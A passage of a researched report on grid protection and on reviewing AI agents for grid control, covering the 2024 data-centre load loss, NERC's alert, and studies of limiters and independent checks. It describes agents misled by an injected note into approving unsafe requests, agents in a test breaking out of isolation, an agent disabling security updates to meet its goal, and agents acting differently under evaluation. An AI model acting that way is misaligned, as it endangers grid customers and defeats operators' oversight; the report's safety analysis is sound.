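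The dispute is mainly about who should have provided the missing voltage control. In April 2026, Spain's energy regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies for alleged "serious" ones.

### July 2024: 1,500 MW of data centres

Large customers can cause the reverse problem, a sudden surplus of power. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the eastern North American grid within about 80 seconds. News reports placed the event in northern Virginia, but NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* identifies the location only as an area with many data centres.

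The incident began when a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays disconnected the line in 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls then tried three times to reconnect it at each end, and every attempt brought the fault back. Two of these six attempts coincided, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, including the one from the original fault. Each dip took the voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal. Relays cleared the fault correctly every time.

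Data centres have batteries that take over when voltage dips, and many return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and a typical scheme moves the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

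Losing so much demand raised frequency to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 107% of normal. Neither was dangerous, but operators had to switch off capacitors to bring the voltage down. No utility equipment had disconnected any of the load. The line's relays and reclosing controls had worked, and so had the data centres' backup systems. Nobody had checked how the reclosing sequence and the counting scheme would work together. If the line had tried to reclose only once, at both ends at the same time, it would have caused two dips instead of six, too few to trigger a scheme that counts to three.

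### Why many identical devices act as one

NERC puts centralised backup units in data centres at 2 to 5 MW each, so 1,260 MW would be several hundred units. They disconnected together because they used the same rule and the same dips reached all of them.

Suppose a region has 1,000 units of 1.5 MW, and each has a 1% chance of disconnecting during a fault. If the units respond independently, about 10 disconnect in a typical fault, and the grid loses around 15 MW. The standard deviation is only about 5 MW, so a loss of even 50 MW is extremely unlikely. If all the units follow the same rule and one fault in a hundred triggers it, the average loss is still 15 MW, but 99 faults in a hundred cause no loss and the other removes 1,500 MW at once, as much as a large power station produces.

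Neither an average failure rate nor a test of one unit can show the risk of many devices disconnecting together. Under the N-1 rule, devices that respond to the same event in the same way count as one device, even if they have different owners.

If data centres had different settings, they would not all disconnect at once. If a third of the 1,260 MW had been set to disconnect after three dips in a minute, a third after four and a third after five, the first group would have disconnected at the third dip and the second five seconds later, at the fourth. The last group would have stayed connected, because no one-minute period in July 2024 contained more than four dips. The loss would have been 840 MW in two steps. Designers of load shedding stagger its thresholds for the same reason.

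Staggering the thresholds was not enough in Spain, because each trip raised the voltage for the remaining plants. Relays with different thresholds can still trip almost together if each trip pushes the voltage past the next threshold, as in the example of the three solar farms. In Virginia, the data centres followed the same rule and responded to the same external trigger, and each would have disconnected even if the others had not.

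Copies of one AI agent could create the same kind of risk. If fifty companies each let a copy reduce demand by up to 30 MW, and all fifty copies make the full reduction in response to one false market notice, the grid loses 1,500 MW of demand, even though no single company approved a reduction of that size.

### Larger losses and NERC's alert

The losses have grown. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, reports that NERC counted two data-centre losses of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many of more than 100 MW. On 22 July 2026, a line in Ashburn, Virginia, developed a fault, and data centres drawing more than 3,000 MW, about 3% of demand on PJM's grid, switched to backup power. PJM reported a measurable change in frequency but no harm to reliability.

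The same loss of demand would be more serious on a smaller grid, such as the one in Texas. If frequency there responds about as strongly to lost demand as to lost generation, losing 3,000 MW of demand would raise it by around 0.45 Hz. Texas rules requiring large loads to ride through brief disturbances took effect on 1 August 2026.

NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May 2026. It was only the third in the organisation's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). An earlier alert had shown that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the losses happen within seconds and leave little or no time for operators to respond. The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation,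 Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven essential actions:

1. Planners should obtain detailed models of each site, including its protection settings and backup supplies.
2. They should study how much of this load an area can support, and which faults could make large amounts of it disconnect together.
3. They should review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or changes its use, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.
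4. Transmission owners should test sites before they enter service, if possible by moving voltage 10% up and down with the computers running.
5. Planners and owners should make sure that ordinary faults don't cut off these loads, and help customers to improve their ride-through.
6. Owners should install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance.
7. Control rooms should set up direct communication with the sites and give them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

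Grid companies had to respond to the alert by 3 August, but they face no penalty if they don't carry out its actions. The alert doesn't bind data centres, whose own equipment caused the disconnections. The main requirement of the fifth action excludes reductions that customers' equipment initiates, as in July 2024. For those reductions, transmission owners only have to work with customers on improvements "where possible". The second action does cover such reductions, so planners should at least know how large a loss to prepare for.

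In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for computing loads by 31 December 2026. NERC's draft criteria would cover sites of 20 MW or more, including many far smaller than the largest AI data centres.

Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong. Each owner has good reason to disconnect early, because switching to a battery costs almost nothing and losing a data centre's computers is very expensive. Companies then copied the same designs from site to site. He wants data centres to stop using counting schemes that keep them off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish their reclosing sequences so that customers can set their equipment to match. He acknowledges that some existing equipment can't ride through a fault at all, and that some of the design changes would take years.

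## Which safeguards of existing controls an AI agent can and cannot match

### The argument from precedent

Grid companies already let machines take drastic actions without human approval. Relays disconnect lines, remedial action schemes trip whole power stations, and in August 2019 load shedding cut off more than a million British customers before control room staff could have approved it. Restoring power later does not undo the harm of an outage. Protection systems also misoperate, and did so more than a thousand times in North America in 2024. Regulators accept these risks because people react too slowly and the grid would be more dangerous without automatic protection.

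A developer can therefore argue that it is inconsistent to require human approval for every action an AI agent takes. On this view, a regulator should measure how often the agent errs and how much harm its errors cause, and hold it to the same standard as a relay. The developer can add that existing controls often fail because they use only a few inputs. An agent that compared the frozen AGC reading of January 2019 with the company's other meters might have found the error on the first day.

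Supporters of AI in control rooms make parts of this argument. GE Vernova, which sells grid software, states in *AI Enters the Power Grid Control Room* that weather, small generators, changing demand and new regulation have "overwhelmed traditional grid management practices", and recommends more automation. The company bases its case on need and doesn't mention relays as a precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, also stresses speed, but the tools it describes give recommendations to operators, who still decide.

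A bolder suggestion treats AI agents like staff instead of relays. An agent would count as a person who has passed a background check and security training, and would get full electronic access to the systems that run the main grid. A commentary on Energy Central, a power industry website, describes this suggestion and firmly rejects it.

### The reply

Opponents answer that existing controls were given authority because they are narrow, studied in advance and repeatable. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* likewise distinguishes agents from traditional automation because agents can create new sequences of actions and change their tactics as they go. The Energy Central commentary argues that nobody can definitively audit a language model or fix a fault in one, because the same problem may return in a slightly different form. It concludes that an agent should never control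 a system that operates or monitors the main grid. CISA and PJM are less absolute, but neither supports autonomous operation today.

Speed is also a weaker reason for autonomy in an agent than in existing controls, because an agent works at roughly the pace of control room staff and a person can usually approve its actions in time. The claim that people are too slow applies to agents mainly when staff have too much to do at once, as in Spain on the morning of the 2025 blackout. Even there, automatically switched reactors could have done much of their work without a language model.

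AI agents also do not yet have an error rate that can be compared with that of relays. The relay figures come from thousands of operations on real grids every year, while the experiments described below all took place on simulated networks.

Official guidance has not settled the question. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from November 2024, before researchers had published any of these experiments. In 2025 the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, proposed bright-line criteria for AI in industrial control, in a briefing that lists people from NERC, a US national laboratory and equipment manufacturers. The CISA principles and the Australian-led advice on agents followed. None of these documents is a binding grid standard.

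The table compares existing controls with an agent on six properties.

| Property | Existing controls | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of actions | Engineers list every action in advance | Software can fix the list, but not the order in which the agent uses it |
| Simulation before service | Planners study the emergencies a control is built for | Developers can test a sample of situations, and software can simulate each action before releasing it |
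| Independent backup | Separate devices take their own measurements | Possible if the backup uses different data |
| Repeatable response | The same inputs and settings produce the same action | Lacking, although a fixed check around the agent can be repeatable |
| Traceable cause | Settings and recordings explain most trips | Software can record inputs and actions, but the reasons remain uncertain |
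| Review after a change | Rules define which changes need approval | The owner can follow similar rules if it controls the model version |

### A fixed set of actions

Software around a language model can restrict what the model does. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested this on a computer model of the Greek transmission network. The language model could request any of nine approved tools, and separate software enforced four rules:

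- Only approved tools run.
- No task takes more than a set number of steps, normally five.
- No action with side effects runs without an operator's approval.
- Every number the operator receives comes from a calculation or a checked input, not from the language model.

The researchers ran 118 tasks three times with each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. Some tasks included corrupted data or attempts to manipulate the model. All four rules held in every run, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request. When they removed the surrounding software, one of the models carried out the restricted action without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and only 39% of its answers contained numbers that the calculations supported.

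This is good evidence that software can enforce limits that a model would not keep to by itself. It is weaker evidence about grid switching, because the actions that needed approval were simulations and forecasts. The test program also approved requests automatically, so the results don't show what a busy operator would notice. In three runs, the model submitted requests to simulate the loss of one line when the task named two. The software held each request for approval, as it should, but only someone who compared the request with the original task would have seen the mistake.

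A fixed list of actions still allows many possible sequences. On a network with 20 lines, an agent that may open one line has 20 choices. If it may open three, there are 1,140 combinations, and if it may open five and the order matters, there are almost 1.9 million sequences. A reviewer can check every row of a remedial action scheme's table, but not every sequence available to this agent. Software can reduce the number by capping how many lines are open at once or how many megawatts the agent may move in an hour. Limiting the agent to one open line brings the choices back to 20 but removes much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

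These limits work only if the agent has no other route to the equipment, so a reviewer needs to know what enforces each limit as well as what the limit is. *TwinGridShield* gives the agent no login for the control system, so every command has to pass through a separate check. Geller (2026), in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl*, reports that three-quarters of organisations do not fully oversee the accounts that agents and other AI tools use, though the figure is not specific to utilities. In July 2026, according to the evaluation group METR, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

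### Simulation before service

Planners simulate a load-shedding or remedial action scheme before it enters service. Developers can simulate an agent too, but they can't test everything it might do. Researchers have therefore added a second simulation that tests each action just before the agent takes it. Relays and load shedding have no such check because they act too quickly for one.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* describes one such system, Grid-Agent (2025). One agent plans changes to bring a network back within its limits, and a second agent tests them in a simulated copy. If a change makes matters worse, the system can undo it in the simulation before it reaches the real network. Its developers tested it on standard networks, including some with 30 and 69 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect).

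Simulating a remedy can show that it is bad, but the agent still has to find a good one. GridDebugAgent, tested in the same tutorial, repaired 17 of 39 simulated emergencies and reduced total violations by 52%. If a repair failed on a live grid, an operator would have to take over with some of the agent's changes already in place.

*TwinGridShield* checks commands with a fixed calculation instead of a second agent. Before releasing a command, it works out how power would flow afterwards. It refuses the command and refers it to a person if the command would cut off part of the network, push a line or generator past its limit, or disconnect too many customers.

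The study tested this on a network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. A random program replaced the language model and proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 simulated attack trials. A check of command format alone released all 421, and a filter for suspicious wording released 210. The power-flow check released none and took less than a millisecond.

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the same network model decided which actions were unsafe and which ones to release. The study therefore also tested the check with errors in its model:

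| Size of error | Unsafe actions released, wrong customer demand | Unsafe actions released, overstated line ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in demand were random, so they partly cancelled out across the network, but overstated ratings all made the check more permissive. If the model gives a line's limit as 100 MW and the true limit is 80 MW, the check will allow an action that puts 90 MW on the line. A safety margin would prevent this, but it would also block some safe actions.

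Mistakes like this are common on real grids, where wrong relay settings cause misoperations. The check also covered only one action at a time and did not calculate voltage, so it could not have detected the problem that started the Spanish blackout.

### Independent backup

A check gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Xia (2026) studied this in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, using a simulated local network with 26 solar installations. The operator had limited their output to keep voltage down, and an agent or program requested higher limits. A request was unsafe if granting it would push voltage more than 5% above normal anywhere on the network.

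Xia simulated a "true" network that neither the agent nor the check could access directly. The operator had its own network model and a set of measurements, some from the solar installations. The study covered 1,654 requests, all close to the voltage limit. With correct data, a check based on the operator's model approved only 3% of the unsafe requests. Xia then assumed that an attacker controlled the data from the solar installations and made that data look consistent with the other measurements.

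| Check | Unsafe requests approved with false data | Safe requests refused with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Network model with a test for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, plus separate smart meters and a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking again did not help because the second answer came from the same false source. A larger margin did not help either, because the margin that stopped most of the attacks also blocked every safe request in the study. Smart meters worked much better because the attacker did not control them.

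When the same false data mislead both the agent and the check on its decisions, their agreement looks like confirmation even though it comes from a shared error. Duplicate relays have the same problem when they fail for the same reason.

How the check uses the independent data also matters. The operator's software normally combines all its measurements into a single estimate of the network's state. When Xia added the smart meter readings to this estimate, the false data largely outweighed them, and the check approved 32% of unsafe requests. When the check instead compared the same readings directly with the voltage limit, it approved 8%. Both versions were set to refuse the same share of safe requests in development.

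It is easy to overestimate how independent a safeguard is. An attack designed specifically for the smart-meter check at first got 87% of unsafe requests through, because one part of the calculation still relied on data from the solar installations. After Xia replaced that data with the operator's own settings, 20% got through.

Some shared errors occur without an attacker. Local networks have three separate conductors, called phases, and the operator's records sometimes list a solar installation on the wrong one. With such an error, the ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests and the smart-meter check approved 12%. The smart meters were less useful here because the operator used the same records to identify each meter's phase.

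The better check refused about a fifth of safe requests, which would then go to a person. These requests were all within 1% of the limit, so the check should refuse a much smaller share of safe requests in ordinary operation. Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, which is fast enough for raising a solar limit but too slow for stopping a cascade.

Relays and load shedding don't depend on an agent's data, but they protect equipment and the system as a whole, not a district that an agent has disconnected by mistake. A second language model that reads the same information as the first is a weaker backup. Xia cites a 1986 experiment in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

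### A repeatable response

A control can behave repeatably and still be unsafe. Many of the worst failures described in earlier sections came from controls that did exactly what their settings required, including the zone 3 relay at Sammis, the San Onofre scheme and Britain's loss-of-mains relays. Repeatability made the problem larger when data centres disconnected together in July 2024.

Xia's second experiment supports the same conclusion. It compared a fixed program with three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) on the solar task. In the tests with false data, the program relied on the operator's voltage estimate and carried out all 58 unsafe requests. Each of the three agents received the same 58 requests, and none caused a violation. The agents were not required to read the smart meters, but did so in 89% to 100% of cases. They often found that the voltage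 was higher than the estimate, and reduced the request, refused it or passed it on.

The agents were also more cautious than necessary. When the data were correct and the request was safe, they released 68% to 76% of the requested solar output, while the fixed program combined with the smart-meter check released 96%.

The agents' good judgement was not dependable. When Xia added a note saying verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The note did not affect Opus. Xia also cites a study in which persistent manipulation led AI operators of a simulated nuclear control room to lose critical safety functions. In the solar experiment, the smart-meter check blocked all the violations the note had caused. Across all conditions in which Xia applied the check to the agents' decisions, it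 removed seven violations and added none.

In a third experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could use the check as a tool, and they did so in at least 93% of cases when it was optional. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases with the optional check and 12 with the compulsory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14, but these differences could easily be chance. Nearly all the remaining violations were requests that the check had wrongly approved. A compulsory check is still worthwhile because an agent may skip an optional one, but it can't be more reliable than its calculation.

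Repeatability is valuable mainly because it makes testing and repair easier. If a relay trips at 40 ohms and at 56 ohms under otherwise identical conditions, an engineer can be confident that it will trip at 50. If the setting proves wrong, the owner can change it and know what the relay will do next time. One successful trial of an agent is much weaker evidence of how it will behave, because the agent may respond differently to the same situation or to a slightly reworded alarm.

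Statistics can partly make up for this. If an agent has a constant probability p of failing and each trial is independent, the number of trials without a failure needed to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below p is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

An agent has to pass about 3,000 trials in a row to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. Xia's 1,500 trials with agents cost $61, so 30,000 similar ones would cost around $1,200, a small expense for a utility. It is harder to build a simulator that resembles the real grid closely enough and to choose trials that represent the situations the agent will meet, including rare emergencies, since passing easy cases would prove very little about those.

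Developers can also turn down the randomness in a language model's output. Mylonas and colleagues set it to zero, but still repeated their tests because the software that runs the model can introduce small variations. It is more practical to accept that the agent varies and to add a repeatable check on its output. Engineers can then test the check much as they would a relay, though it will protect the grid only against the dangers it calculates.

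### A traceable cause

After a relay trips, an engineer can compare its settings with a recording of the voltage and current. This usually reveals the cause, but some causes remain unexplained, as with the speed sensor problem at Little Barford. An agent's actions should not have to be perfectly explainable, since those of existing equipment aren't.

Software can keep a good record of what an agent did. The system that Mylonas and colleagues built stores every tool request, refusal, approval and result, and the records matched the system's responses in all 590 runs of their main test. *TwinGridShield* links each log entry to the one before, so altering an entry leaves a detectable break.

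These records don't show why a language model chose an action. A model can write a convincing explanation afterwards, but *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* distinguishes such explanations from testable evidence. An investigator could get better evidence by rerunning the recorded case many times with one input changed. If the agent opens a line in 90 of 100 runs with a certain maintenance note and in 5 of 100 without it, the note was very probably a cause. This works only if the company has kept the exact model version, instructions, data and tools.

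The expert Wilden quotes says most utilities are not ready for this kind of investigation because they could not reconstruct what an AI system did. Wilden also reports that outputs nobody can audit are one reason utilities don't use AI more widely.

An article in Utility Dive describes AI tools that sort warnings about possible network intrusions. If a tool receives 10,000 warnings a day and passes 500 to staff, it has dismissed 9,500, and the article argues that most utilities could not show why. Grid control is a different task, but an agent that monitors a grid will also often decide to do nothing. A company that records only completed actions will have no way to investigate an emergency the agent missed.

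Regulators have begun to look at these practices. Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* that New York's regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in utilities' increasing use of AI.

The Energy Central commentary is right that an audit of a language model can't rule out every future fault. But a utility would install the model as part of a larger system, and an auditor can examine the fixed software that decides which commands reach the equipment. If that software alone keeps every permitted action safe, the utility doesn't need a complete explanation of the model. The commentary's objection is much harder to answer if safety depends on the model choosing well.

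### Review after a change

Rules require a new approval when a remedial action scheme is functionally modified, and an agent's owner could follow similar rules. A new data source changes what the agent monitors, a new tool changes the actions it can take, and a new language model or new instructions change its logic.

An agent needs retesting even after a change that should make it safer. Xia gave the agents written instructions for checking each request and tested them with the wrong phase records. Out of 23 unsafe requests, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. With so few cases, these changes may be due to chance, but they don't support the assumption that clearer instructions always make an agent safer.

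Changes to the fixed software deserve the strictest review. When Mylonas and colleagues switched between four language models, the share of ordinary tasks completed correctly ranged from 87% to 93%, but all four rules held with every model. A reviewer might reasonably approve a new model more quickly if the fixed software can keep every permitted action safe without the model's help. The shorter review should still test performance, since an agent that obeys every limit may choose worse remedies than the one it replaces.

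The owner also has to know when a change has happened. Mylonas and colleagues ran all four models on their own computers, so nobody else could alter them. A utility that uses a supplier's online model would need a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of updates and allows time for testing. The supplier would also have to keep old versions available for investigations.

New alarms, work orders and weather reports arrive too often for anyone to approve each one, and any of them may affect what an agent does. The limits on the agent's actions therefore have to hold whatever these inputs contain.

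When a new line is added to the grid, an agent that reads an up-to-date network model could adapt without being reprogrammed, whereas a relay keeps its old settings until an engineer revises them. But if staff forget to enter the line or its correct rating, the agent and its check will both use the wrong data. The check therefore needs to be re-evaluated against the real network regularly, as planners do for remedial action schemes at least every five years, and sooner if a change to the grid affects the actions it judges.

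## Reviewing a proposed agent: a worked example

In this invented example, a transmission operator wants an AI agent to switch six shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and so lower voltage. Each reactor absorbs 100 Mvar and is at a different 400 kV substation. Voltage must stay between 380 and 420 kV. When it rises above 415 kV or falls below 385 kV, the agent would have five minutes to connect or disconnect reactors without human approval. Staff now do this by hand about 20 times a year, sometimes late because they are busy with other alarms.

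Suppose the short-circuit power is 10,000 megavolt-amperes and each reactor affects all six substations equally. Switching one reactor then changes voltage by 1%, or 4 kV, according to the rough formula used earlier for Spain. Real reactors affect distant substations less, so an actual review would use a network model.

### Would a fixed rule do the job?

A relay at each substation could connect its reactor when voltage has stayed above 415 kV for ten seconds, and disconnect it after ten seconds below 385 kV. Engineers would give the six relays slightly different delays so that they don't all switch at once. The thresholds are 30 kV apart and one reactor moves voltage by only 4 kV, so a reactor would not keep switching back and forth.

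The rule is also faster. At 415 kV, voltage is 5 kV below its limit, so an agent that takes the full five minutes acts in time only if voltage rises by less than 1 kV a minute. The relay would act in time even if voltage rose by almost 30 kV a minute. On the morning of the 2025 blackout, voltage at some Spanish substations rose by about 6 kV a minute.

An agent might still do better at choosing which reactor to switch, or at preparing for the evening fall in demand. The operator can test this by replaying last year's 20 events once each with the staff's actual decisions, the fixed rule, a conventional optimisation program and the agent. Comparing the agent only with manual switching would not show whether it does better than the rule or the optimisation program. If the rule handles 19 events well and the agent handles all 20, the operator has to justify a new kind of control for the sake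 of one event a year.

CISA advises operators to consider whether an established capability meets their needs before they turn to AI. Its guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI for generator maintenance that sets targets in advance, such as 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest also asking whether the organisation could reduce or eliminate the task. In this example, better voltage control by power stations might make reactor switching less frequent.

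Suppose the replay shows that the agent would need only half as many switching operations as the rule, which would reduce wear on the breakers. The operator keeps the fixed rule as a backup but moves its thresholds to 418 and 382 kV, and the review continues.

### Inputs, actions and limits

The operator should be able to describe the agent's powers on one page.

| Item | Entry for this agent |
|---|---|
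| Inputs | Voltage and breaker positions at six substations, no more than ten seconds old; demand forecast; planned outages |
| Excluded inputs | Email, maintenance notes, web pages |
| Actions | Connect or disconnect one of six named reactors |
| Limits | One operation every two minutes; four a day for each reactor |
| Operating conditions | All six substations in normal service; frequency between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz; no declared emergency |
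| Outside these conditions | The agent loses its authority and the fixed rule takes over |

The last two rows follow an approach that *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* takes from a safety standard for road vehicles. Designers define the conditions a system is built for and include a way to detect when it has left them and switch to a safe fallback.

The wording of the goal also needs review, because an agent may meet a goal in a way nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to minimise the time above 415 kV might switch reactors dozens of times a day. The daily cap would prevent that however the goal is worded.

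For each limit, the reviewer should ask what enforces it. An engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to open a transmission line and to switch a reactor five times in a day. If the control system blocks both attempts, that is good evidence that it enforces those limits. An instruction telling the agent not to take such actions is not sufficient evidence.

### The worst wrong action at the worst moment

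If one faulty component makes a remedial action scheme operate by mistake, the grid must remain stable and within its limits. For an agent, the equivalent fault is any sequence of commands it can send. The reviewer should therefore simulate the most harmful sequence, however unlikely it seems. The first simulation should leave out the limits in the table, in case they fail.

On a quiet night, all six reactors are connected and voltage is 415 kV. If the agent disconnects them all, voltage rises by 24 kV to 439 kV. If nearby generators have overvoltage relays set at 435 kV, those generators trip and stop absorbing reactive power, which raises voltage further. On a winter evening, no reactors are connected and voltage is 388 kV. Connecting all six lowers it to 364 kV, which is 16 kV below the permitted range.

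The result is worse when the network is weak. If line outages halve the short-circuit power, each reactor changes the voltage by 8 kV, and the mistake on the quiet night raises the voltage to 463 kV. The study therefore has to cover planned outages and low demand as well as an average day.

Satisfactory evidence is a set of simulations that identifies the worst hour and the worst sequence, run on a network model that someone has checked against recent measurements. An average error from the agent's trials isn't enough, and neither is an assurance that the agent would never switch all six reactors. In this case the simulations show that the agent needs a limiter that doesn't depend on it.

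### Removing one input or component

The reviewer next asks the operator to break things one at a time in a simulator connected to real control equipment:

- Freeze one voltage reading at 412 kV while the true voltage rises.
- Report a reactor as connected when it is not.
- Make one reactor's breaker fail to move.
- Cut the link between the agent and the substations.
- Shut down the language model after it has switched two of the three reactors it planned to switch.

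For each test, the operator should predict what will happen and how quickly, and then show a recording that matches. In the frozen-reading test, the agent does nothing, and the fixed rule connects a reactor soon after the true voltage passes 418 kV. This works only if the rule takes its reading from a different voltage transformer. The last test checks that the grid is within limits after every step, because a plan that is safe only when complete can fail halfway.

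A model that runs on a supplier's computers adds another component that can fail. CISA advises owners to ask whether a product can work on their own premises. Kroposki's presentation *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, states that NERC's cyber security standards currently allow no cloud service.

"A second copy of the agent will take over" is a weak answer at this step, because both copies could make the same mistake, just as both AGC control centres crashed on the same new code in December 2019. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are less cautious. They recommend redundant agents that validate each other's outputs, and approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. This may catch random errors, but Xia's solar experiments showed that a check is worth little when it relies on the same false data as the decision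 it checks.

### Relays, load shedding and other schemes

Each control may work properly and still undo what another has done. Suppose a heavily loaded line trips and voltage falls from 396 to 384 kV. A remedial action scheme immediately disconnects two reactors, which brings voltage back up to 392 kV. The agent made its plan before the line tripped, and the plan calls for both reactors to be connected, so the agent reconnects them and voltage falls back to 384 kV.

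The simplest remedy is to block the agent for, say, 15 minutes after any relay or scheme operates nearby. Load shedding needs similar treatment because it also changes voltage. The frequency condition in the table suspends the agent before load shedding starts, but the operator still has to decide who will restore the agent's authority and when.

The operator also needs the actual settings of generators' voltage relays, including any on the lower-voltage side of a transformer, where the 2025 Granada trip began. If a neighbouring company uses the same agent, the study also has to cover the case where both copies make the same mistake at the same time.

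A good answer lists every automatic control that could operate at any voltage the agent can cause, and includes simulations of those that could affect one another. A letter from each owner confirming that its own equipment works is not an adequate answer.

### An independent limiter and a safe state

The limiter for this agent can be simple. It has two rules:

1. Never disconnect a reactor when voltage is above 405 kV, and never connect one when it is below 395.
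2. Release one command at a time, and take a new voltage measurement before releasing the next.

The worst the agent can now do by itself is disconnect a reactor at 405 kV, which raises voltage to 409 kV, or connect one at 395 kV, which lowers it to 391 kV. On the weak network, the same actions take voltage to 413 kV and 387 kV, still inside the permitted range. Even if the limiter's reading is 7 kV too low, a wrong disconnection on the weak network raises voltage only to 420 kV. The limiter would also have stopped the agent from reconnecting the reactors at 392 kV in the previous example.

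Both rules are necessary. If each substation applied only the first, all six could read 405 kV and release a disconnection at the same moment, raising the voltage on the normal network to 429 kV. The second rule therefore has to cover all six substations together.

The limiter always lets the agent connect a reactor at 415 kV or disconnect one at 385 kV, which is the work the operator wants it to do. It does block some sensible preparation, such as disconnecting a reactor at 407 kV shortly before demand rises. The operator should accept this loss, because allowing such actions would mean trusting the agent's forecast.

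The limiter needs its own voltage measurement and settings that the agent can't change. The reviewer can test this by sending the limiter a false command for every reactor at once. A limiter that is another language model, or that reads voltage from the same database as the agent, is not independent.

The limiter can stop wrong actions but can't make the agent act when it should, so there must also be a safe state. The Australian Signals Directorate advises that uncertain agents should stop by default and refer the problem to a person. Its guidance is partly meant for critical infrastructure but focuses on IT environments. On a grid, voltage keeps rising after the agent has stopped. CISA, which writes for industrial control, recommends returning to conventional automation or manual operation. For this agent, the safe state is that the reactors stay where they are, the agent loses access,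 the fixed rule remains active and staff receive an alarm. The safe state can't be to connect or disconnect all the reactors, because the first would be unsafe on a winter evening and the second would be unsafe at night.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is planning guidance that would support this arrangement. Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) lists deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the needs of critical infrastructure. Their examples include autonomous robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, so they seem more open than CISA to autonomy within fixed limits. But the note only announces guidance and sets no requirements.

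### Running beside the operators

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in live operation. In its first live stage, this agent should receive real data and record what it would do, but have no means of sending a command.

Staff should not see the agent's proposals at first, because they might follow them, and their agreement would then be little evidence that the proposals were good. After each event, an engineer simulates both the staff's choice and the agent's, and judges which gave the better voltage. Staff can be wrong too, so how often the agent agreed with them is a poor measure of its quality.

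The trial also has to count the times when the agent should do nothing. An agent that checks voltage every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year, and in nearly all of them it should not switch the reactors. These checks provide a lot of evidence about needless switching, but less than 105,000 independent tests would, because consecutive checks are so similar.

Such a trial can't show how the agent reacts to the results of its own actions, because those actions are never carried out. The operator needs the simulator for that. For this step, a complete log of a year or more is sufficient evidence if it includes every disagreement and an engineer's verdict on each. A demonstration on a few events chosen by the supplier is not enough.

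### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes no errors in n independent trials. The formula in the previous section then simplifies to:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3/n

This works because an agent with an error rate of p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. For example, an agent that errs 1% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row about 5% of the time.

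| To show an error rate below | Clean trials needed | Years at 20 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 |

A single error raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need around 470 events, or more than 23 years, to show an error rate below 1%. The grid would have changed long before then, and the operator would probably have replaced the agent.

Simulation can produce 3,000 trials in days, but they are worth less than 3,000 real events. Suppose the operator makes 150 variations of each of last year's 20 events. Variations of one event resemble each other, and statisticians correct for this with the formula:

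effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of variations per event, and r measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.5, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. A record with no errors then shows only that the error rate on events like these is below about 7%.

More variations don't help with problems the simulator leaves out. If one real event in a hundred involves a frozen reading and the simulator never freezes one, even a million clean trials won't test how the agent handles it. Agents also pose testing problems that relays don't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing tests.

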